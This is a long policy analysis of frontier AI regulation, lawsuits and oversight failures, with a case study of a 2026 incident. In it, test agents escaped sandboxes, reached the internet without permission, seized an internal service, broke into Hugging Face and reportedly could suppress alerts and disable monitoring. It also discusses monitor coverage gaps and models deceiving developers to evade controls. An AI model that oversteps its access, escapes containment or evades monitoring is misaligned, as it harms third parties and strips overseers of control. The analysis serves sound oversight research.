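| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
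| Disclosure | Public safety framework and a report with each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Similar to California | Risk assessments and technical documents, mainly to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Reports required | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
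| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit; the code generally expects outside testing |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU market |

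New York copied much of California's text word for word, but its reporting deadline is shorter and may also start earlier. Developers in New York have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California gives them 15 days from when they discover it. If a company's engineers spent two months trying to explain strange network traffic, the company could argue in California that the 15 days hadn't started. New York could argue that its 72 hours started with the first logs that pointed to a break-in.

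Both deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve death, injury, or a disaster that kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of such a disaster. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and copied its records but nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it under either law. OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the break-in at Hugging Face for the same reason.

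When companies do report, the public learns little. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an attorney general could demand it during that time.

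Neither state sets a limit on acceptable risk. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds and safeguards, and the state can punish it for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. The fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. But this power to stop a model covers only the European market. The Commission could keep a model from customers in Paris while its developer continued to use it in San Francisco, where AI agents might be running the riskiest experiments.

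### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told CGTN (2026) that the government needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk".

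On 29 September, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

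1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
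4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The second layer would fill a gap, because most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored gave internal auditors no role. The fourth may add much less at Meta, where Zuckerberg can elect every director who might sit on the committee. None of the layers includes an explicit power to halt a training run or a release.

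The accord also has no enforcer and no penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories acknowledged only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

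The promises could still gain some legal force. A company that falsely tells customers an outside auditor checks its controls may be breaking ordinary laws against deceptive business practices. If a large developer wrote the four layers into its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them. Both routes depend heavily on state law, which Congress could override.

### Two companies' plans for Congress

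OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on the day of Trump's June order. Its proposed law would build on the three state laws and give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing centre for frontier models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws' approach to transparency but calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

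| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government's role before a release | CAISI tests the most capable models and recommends safeguards, but can't block a release | Government can block or deter a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Outside review | Yearly audits of compliance, plus periodic technical reviews by certified assessors | At least one independent evaluator publishes a review of the company's tests and risk reports |
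| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", without an amount | Fines tied to worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations |
| State laws on frontier safety | Congress overrides them once a comprehensive federal law exists | Congress overrides them only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have a fixed time to finish its tests. If it ran late because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has a fair reason, since an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up useful models for months. But Congress could also disable the check by underfunding CAISI, and a developer that lobbied against the agency's budget would benefit from the delay it helped cause. The law could instead let CAISI extend the deadline once if it found specific signs of danger.

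Anthropic's plan covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that trained a very capable model before it sold anything. California's heavier duties would not apply to such a company because they depend on revenue.

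Anthropic also wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and suggests lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models improve. The power would apply to deployment, so if agents escaped from a test before release, the government would need some other authority to stop the training run or shut down the agents.

### What companies gain from rules they help write

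Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules or regulator that they serve the industry instead of the public. A large company can benefit from accepting regulation if compliance takes a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost every covered developer $20 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. Revenue thresholds protect start-ups from this cost, but a company just above the threshold would spend the largest share of its revenue on compliance.

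Established developers also gain when a law requires what they already do. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law mostly prevented them from quietly stopping and made less careful competitors do the same. This is useful, but it largely keeps the industry's own standard of adequate safety.

A federal law that overrides the states is more valuable because it would replace several legislatures that could each tighten their rules with one that rarely passes laws on AI. Both companies would accept such a law on some terms, but Anthropic sets a stricter condition and also asks for a power that could stop its own releases. Anthropic has commercial reasons to support some of its other proposals. It already pays and works with outside evaluators, so a legal duty to use them would cost its competitors more.

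New York's law became weaker after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version that passed barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the final text dropped this ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final text also sets lower fines and omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Large developers will have to pay for the new state office that oversees them, though, so its funding doesn't depend on voluntary payments. The outcome fits what the industry wanted, but Hochul may also have had other reasons, such as keeping New York's rules close to California's.

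Lawmakers still need developers' help, because few people outside the companies know how training and testing work. They can guard against self-serving advice by asking what a proposed rule would have changed at the company that proposed it. OpenAI's plan would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A few weeks after the plan was published, experimental models in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. As worded, the reporting rule wouldn't have covered that incident. OpenAI separately proposed outside reviews of internal deployments and monitoring, which might have caught some of the weaknesses earlier.

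### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and only on the claims people bring. In early August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to keep everything related to the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Pennsylvania also joined a coalition demanding transparency, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena for OpenAI.

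A subpoena doesn't guarantee useful answers. In the lawsuit that California filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. But under state pressure, according to Bonta, OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

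Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, which under California law is a condition that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

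The claims named on the complaint's first page rest on California's older laws against unfair competition and nuisances. SB 53 provides only for fines, and its definition of a critical safety incident usually requires serious physical harm. Nuisance law is much vaguer about AI, but it lets a judge order a company to remove a danger.

The fines available under the unfair competition law may not matter much to OpenAI. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost at most $200,000. A judge who counted each misled customer as a separate violation could reach a huge sum, but the state would have to justify that count. A court order could have a much larger effect, especially if the judge appointed an independent monitor to check compliance, because OpenAI couldn't dismiss the monitor for writing a harsh report.

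Timing is the main weakness. The state sued about four months after the break-in, and a trial could take years. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner if the state shows that it will probably win and that waiting would cause serious harm. But the order's rules for containing AI agents would have to make sense even after OpenAI had replaced the models involved.

OpenAI also faces suits from at least eight other states over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Florida's suit, filed in June, has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation plus damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability gives a chief executive a stronger reason to listen to warnings than a fine his company would pay. But these suits mostly concern what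 chatbots tell people, so even large penalties might not change how OpenAI trains or tests its most capable models.

Lawsuits can also reveal information without a ruling. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a delay only because Zico Kolter had to testify in *Musk v. Altman*.

### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

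Unlike most plaintiffs, they are asking a court to act before the disaster they fear happens. They also ask it to restrain five competing companies at once, which answers the companies' usual objection that slowing down alone would only help their rivals.

The nonprofits have a harder case than Bonta. The attorney general can sue under the unfair competition law without showing a loss, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement if it diverted resources to respond to the conduct it is suing over, so the nonprofits may qualify. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt research that no legislature has banned. The judge might well decide that a choice affecting national security and a large part of the economy belongs to elected lawmakers.

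A win would not stop developers outside the case, including those in China. It could also lead executives to stop discussing dangers in public, because their warnings are part of the evidence against them. But the suit could force the companies to explain under oath why they believe they can safely build systems that their leaders describe as potentially catastrophic.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

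A government that can stop a dangerous model can also punish a developer for refusing to do what it wants. In early 2026, after Anthropic asked for limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

The Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere, but the designation went further by discouraging defence contractors from using Claude. Other developers could see that a safety restriction might lose them customers.

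Courts reached different conclusions about two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, each made under a different law. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the laws are different, Anthropic can win one case and still be designated a risk under the other law.

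The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The military's worry is legitimate, since a supplier that changed a model during an operation could endanger soldiers. But a developer needs the same ability to fix a faulty safeguard or withdraw a model that starts behaving dangerously. A safety law might require Anthropic to keep a form of control that the Pentagon treats as a reason to avoid its products.

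Any agency with the power to halt frontier models would need limits on that power. The law could define in advance which dangers justify a halt, require the agency to give written reasons, and keep departments that buy AI out of the decision. Courts would also have to review orders quickly, because a company that won its appeal after a year would already have lost most of the model's commercial value. If each order expired after 30 days unless a judge extended it, a mistaken or vindictive halt would do limited damage, and the agency would still have time to examine a model that might be dangerous.

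## How several checks can fail at once: the 2026 OpenAI incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a safety framework, a group of safety advisers and a board committee that could halt a release. California required it to report the most serious incidents, and METR had studied its internal agents a few months earlier. None of these checks prevented the attack, which Hugging Face detected and contained.

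In a common-cause failure, one fault, such as missing information, disables several checks at once. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs from late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't have all the relevant information. As far as outsiders can tell, directors, evaluators and regulators all depended on the company to recognise the problem and tell them.

### Who knew what, and when

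Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and its shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). "Committee" means the Safety and Security Committee. The last column is partly inference, because OpenAI hasn't said who had authority over each test. The chief executive could presumably have halted the work at any point, but what he knew before the announcement is not public.

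| Date | Staff and executives | Committee | Evaluators, authorities and the public | Who could have stopped the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. Whether executives knew is not public | Not public | No sign that they knew | The team's managers |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a test of hacking skills. Whether executives knew is not public | Not public | No sign that they knew | Managers of the test; on-call staff advised that a stop was not required |
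| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July | Not public | The maker of the affected software learned of a flaw in it; no sign that others knew | Leaders of the incident response, by keeping the tests off |
| 11–13 July | No sign that anyone noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Not public | No sign that evaluators or authorities knew | OpenAI, if it had noticed; Hugging Face, on its own systems |
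| 16–17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data | Not public | Hugging Face announced the breach and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible | OpenAI, if it had recognised its own agents |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the tests, then to connect them to the breach. Executives received regular reports during the response | Not public | Hugging Face learned of the connection on 20 July | OpenAI's responders, who did so |
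| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | Receiving regular briefings | Anyone could read the announcement | OpenAI's responders and executives |

Staff noticed the agents' messages at least twice before the attack, in late May and on 27 June. Yet the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident did not know about the message system or what it meant. They dealt with a compromised server, and the tests were running again two days later. That may have looked reasonable to someone who knew only about the server, but it would have looked much worse if they had also known that agents had been getting onto the internet since May.

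OpenAI could stop a model when the company recognised a danger. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Before the Hugging Face attack, failure to recognise the danger seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of people with the power to act.

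Passing the warning upward might still not have been enough. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, yet on-call staff advised that a stop was unnecessary. A director given the same facts would have helped only by reaching a different conclusion.

Stopping the work also took longer than ordering it to stop. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to shut down the tests. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Someone with the authority to stop work therefore also needs an accurate list of what is running.

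### Checks that depended on OpenAI's own reports

The earliest public evidence that the committee knew anything is from 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the events of May, June or early July.

The answer affects which remedy makes sense. If the committee heard about the escapes in June and let the tests continue, its judgement failed, and it may need different members or more expertise. If nobody told it, the same members might have acted well with better information.

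State regulators were in a similar position. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judged that the incident probably fell below the thresholds in New York and Illinois too. It concluded that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but it hasn't published the dates. A broader law would have produced a report in July but done little in May, when OpenAI had not yet recognised that it had a serious incident to report.

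Hugging Face could detect the attack from its own computer records, without OpenAI's help, and warn the public before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the two investigations met when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them after the breach.

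OpenAI says in its August report that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. The company might eventually have traced the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, but the alert came eight days after the attack began and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. California's complaint, by contrast, describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, and critics sometimes give Hugging Face all the credit for the discovery.

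### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. The company admits it handled early warnings poorly. Its technical report says some signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have".

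OpenAI's corrective steps address several of these weaknesses. The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, use tools in training or tests. Besides the 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, it is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. It is also setting clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In August it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

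OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it is not a fully independent test, because the company improved the monitors during the investigation by studying what these agents had done. The monitors may do less well on an incident unlike this one.

OpenAI's report also recommends several independent security controls, because capable agents may defeat any one of them. Its plan for human review has less redundancy. Alerts go to OpenAI's staff, who decide what to escalate, and the published steps don't include automatically copying the committee or an outside evaluator. If staff misread another alert, the people above them could again fail to learn of it.

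Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. The evidence that it was foreseeable is strong, since staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. It was probably avoidable too, because it grew out of tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July. It is harder to judge how careless the June decision was, because OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its responders handle or how many turn out to be harmless, and a team that stopped testing after every alert would complete very few tests.

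OpenAI's defence that it has been open about the incident is partly right. The company announced its role within a day of making the connection, and its August report contains many embarrassing details that no law required it to publish. But the report is much less detailed about the people involved than about the agents. Readers can follow the agents' activity almost minute by minute, but can't tell whom the team in May informed or who approved the restart in July.

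### What the investigations covered

Outsiders began asking questions before OpenAI had many answers. At a press event on 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, declined to give details because the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). A week later, Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called for Congress to investigate. On 31 July, Ogles (2026), who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Sam Altman about making test environments more secure and transparent.

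By then OpenAI had let in outside researchers. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days in its offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then twice brought them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

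The terms of their review left out the questions that matter most for oversight. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May. The researchers also didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to fix the problems. They studied why the agents behaved as they did, but not why the company failed to act on what its employees had seen.

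OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. METR said the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also disclosed that the researchers worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

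METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data. Interviews would be especially useful for finding out where the warning in May stopped being passed on.

On 21 September, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could control more capable systems.

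California obtained information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control but admitted more than 80 to his office. If both counts use the same definition, the public knew about at most a third of them. Bonta's investigation began about two months after the attack, too late to prevent it, though it could help prevent later incidents.

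### An invented example: four checks with a shared fault

Suppose a risk officer, a board committee, an outside evaluator and a regulator each catch 70% of a developer's serious errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81% of the errors, or about 8 in 1,000.

Suppose that in 20% of cases a shared fault disables all four checks, perhaps because nobody relays the first warning. The checks work as before in the other 80%. Together they miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0081, or about 20.6% of errors, roughly 25 times as many as without the shared fault.

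| Arrangement | Serious errors that get through |
| --- | --- |
| Four independent checks | 0.81% |
| The same four, with a shared fault in 20% of cases | 20.6% |
| A fifth check added, with the same fault | 20.2% |
| Four checks that each catch 90%, with the same fault | 20.0% |
| Four checks that each catch 70%, with the fault in only 10% of cases | 10.7% |
| One of the four gets separate information, so the fault disables only the other three | 6.6% |

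These figures are invented. Real checks differ in strength, a shared fault may weaken them rather than disable them, and one incident can't show how often shared faults occur. But the comparison holds for a wide range of numbers. When a shared fault is common, giving one existing check its own source of information can prevent most of the failures, while adding another committee that reads the same reports helps very little.

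An evaluator with direct access to test records, or committee staff who receive severe alerts when the company's responders do, could have questioned the advice on 27 June. Copies of alerts aren't enough, because an alert may fail to go off. The complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. At least one overseer should therefore have another source of information, such as separate network records, interviews with staff, or reports from companies that the agents contact. To limit leaks, a developer might give full records to one outside team and only severe alerts to the others.

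If a developer pays its internal auditors, its outside evaluators and the committee's staff, one budget cut can weaken all three. A pooled fund for evaluators would help protect at least the outside evaluators.

OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate chooses the safety advisers, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. People chosen by the same small group may share its blind spots, so if one of them dismisses a warning, the others may too. Having different people choose the advisers, directors and evaluators would reduce this risk, although experts with similar training can still make the same mistake.

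Nothing public suggests that money or friendly appointments caused OpenAI to miss the warnings in 2026. An independent source of information would probably have helped most, because the leaders who allowed the tests to resume in July did not have the same information as the employees who saw the agents' messages in May.

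## What banks, aviation and other institutions teach

Banking, aviation, auditing, nuclear power and social media have all tried versions of the checks that people now propose for AI companies, and official inquiries have recorded how several of those checks failed. The Swiss authority that supervised the bank Credit Suisse had known about serious weaknesses there for years, whereas OpenAI's leaders lacked information in July 2026. The authority also had legal powers over the bank, which still collapsed in March 2023.

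### Banks that supervised each other

For most of the nineteenth century the United States had no central bank. In 1853, New York's banks founded a clearing house, where they settled each other's cheques once a day, and it gradually began to supervise them too. According to Jaremski (2017, *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed*), a bank generally had to pay a fee and let the clearing house examine its balance sheet before it could join. Members submitted financial statements, accepted further examinations and often had to hold more capital and reserves than state law required. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, when rumours spread about a member, the New York clearing house examined it and could suspend or expel it.

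Members of a bank clearing house had a strong reason to watch each other. In a panic, the clearing house lent members certificates that the other members had to accept as payment. If a borrower defaulted, the rest shared the loss in proportion to their capital. Gary Gorton's *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985) compares the banks in a panic to a single firm.

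During panics, clearing houses stopped giving the public information about individual banks, according to Gorton and Tallman (2016) in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* This protected weak members from runs, but depositors had to trust the member banks as a group.

Many banks also stayed out of their local clearing house. Jaremski studied seven states from 1880 to 1910 and found that only 56.3% of the 1,010 banks in cities with a clearing house had joined. Almost 55% of the non-members in those cities closed during the period, compared with 35% of members. The pattern held after Jaremski accounted for banks' finances and local growth, since sounder banks may have been more likely to join. Once a clearing house opened, members became less likely to close and non-members more likely. Jaremski thinks the non-members took more risk because they wrongly believed the clearing house would protect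 the whole city.

If a few AI developers agreed to supervise each other, customers and governments might likewise feel safer about developers that hadn't joined. The members would also lack the banks' main incentive to supervise each other. A bank that overlooked another member's bad loans could lose its own money, but Google wouldn't have to pay for a disaster that Anthropic's model caused.

### Credit Suisse

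Public supervisors later took over much of this work, with legal powers that range from sending a letter of complaint to withdrawing a bank's licence. After the 2008 financial crisis, many countries added stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. Switzerland, which had rescued its largest bank, UBS, introduced such rules in 2012. They covered capital, cash reserves and organisation, and the biggest banks also had to plan for their own failure.

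The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, FINMA, saw far more of Credit Suisse than any outsider has seen of an AI company. It could read board papers and internal audit reports. By 2022 it was meeting the bank's chair and top executives several times a month, sometimes several times a week. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. About six full-time staff supervised each of Switzerland's two large banks, with help from inspectors and specialists.

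FINMA could demand more capital and restrict the bank's business. It couldn't impose fines, and Swiss law had no regime holding named senior managers responsible for particular areas. FINMA could intervene in the bank's strategy only if it showed that the strategy created risks that the bank's capital didn't sufficiently cover.

Between 2012 and 2022, Credit Suisse lost 32.3 billion Swiss francs overall and paid its staff 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). In October 2022, a journalist's tweet set off speculation about the bank, and customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs. Withdrawals surged again in March 2023. The central bank lent Credit Suisse more than 88 billion francs, but that wasn't enough, and the authorities arranged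 an emergency takeover by UBS.

Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements throughout, partly because FINMA had relaxed them. In 2017 FINMA let the parent company offset a coming change in how it had to value its subsidiaries. FINMA expected this concession to add about 8 billion francs to the parent's reported capital, but by the end of 2019 it was adding 15.3 billion. Without the concession, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The bank could have raised money earlier, when investors were more willing to provide it, but it didn't have to because its official ratio still met the requirements.

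FINMA (2023) said it had exhausted its legal powers and asked for new ones. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee mainly blamed the bank's managers and found no official misconduct that caused the crisis (Swiss Parliament, 2024). But it also noted that FINMA had repeated some requests for years and very rarely turned them into formal rulings. FINMA (2024) welcomed the committee's support for new powers and said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the 2017 concession. The right to fine the bank would probably have helped, but FINMA hadn't fully used the powers it already had.

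Politics made it harder for regulators to be firm with the banks. After about 2015, the Swiss government made concessions to keep its large banks competitive, despite objections from FINMA and the central bank. FINMA's chair resigned in 2020 after political pressure grew and relations with the finance minister worsened. The banks also chose and paid their own audit firms, and the office that oversees those firms didn't begin a special review until after the collapse.

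Reform has been slow. trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted 29 to 16 to make UBS back 90% of its foreign holdings with the highest-quality capital. A committee of the lower house agreed in November, according to *Lex UBS* (2026). By then more than three and a half years had passed since the collapse, long enough for developers to release about twelve major AI models if one appears about every 110 days.

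The comparison with AI fails partly because AI evaluators have no number equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. That ratio has an agreed definition, so the parliamentary committee could later recalculate it and show how much the concession had hidden. The authorities could also sell a failing bank to a competitor within days, whereas a developer can't take back model weights it has published.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

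The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new type of aircraft may fly, but it has long let manufacturers do much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees examined designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected and paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw their work. The FAA had good reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the agency would have needed a much larger staff to replace them.

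The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier versions, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' command. During development, Boeing gave the software more power over the tail and let it act at lower speeds, but still allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it. Some FAA officials who needed to know about these changes never learned of them. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training crews would need. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator, which gave it a commercial reason to keep training short.

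A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

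After an 18-month investigation, a US House committee blamed Boeing's concealment, commercial pressure and weak oversight. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the case as a regulator letting a manufacturer check its own aircraft. That is fair about the design stage, but after the first crash the FAA itself decided to keep the aircraft flying, when it had a written estimate of the danger.

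Congress had expanded delegation in a law signed about three weeks before the first crash. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with their work.

AI developers in the United States face even less oversight than Boeing did, because no federal agency has to approve their models. AI failures are also harder to see. Two crashes of a new aircraft within five months drew worldwide attention, and flight recorders helped investigators connect them. A model that gives bad security advice to thousands of companies might do a lot of damage before anyone noticed a pattern. One encouraging precedent from the Boeing case is that foreign regulators grounded the aircraft without waiting for the United States, and the FAA soon followed.

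### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from its founding. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, much as embedded evaluators now work inside Anthropic. They could see the partnerships through which Enron hid debts and inflated its profits. Andersen had something close to a veto, because Enron would have struggled to keep raising money from investors if Andersen had refused to sign its accounts.

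In 2000 Enron paid Andersen, its auditor, $52 million, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff.

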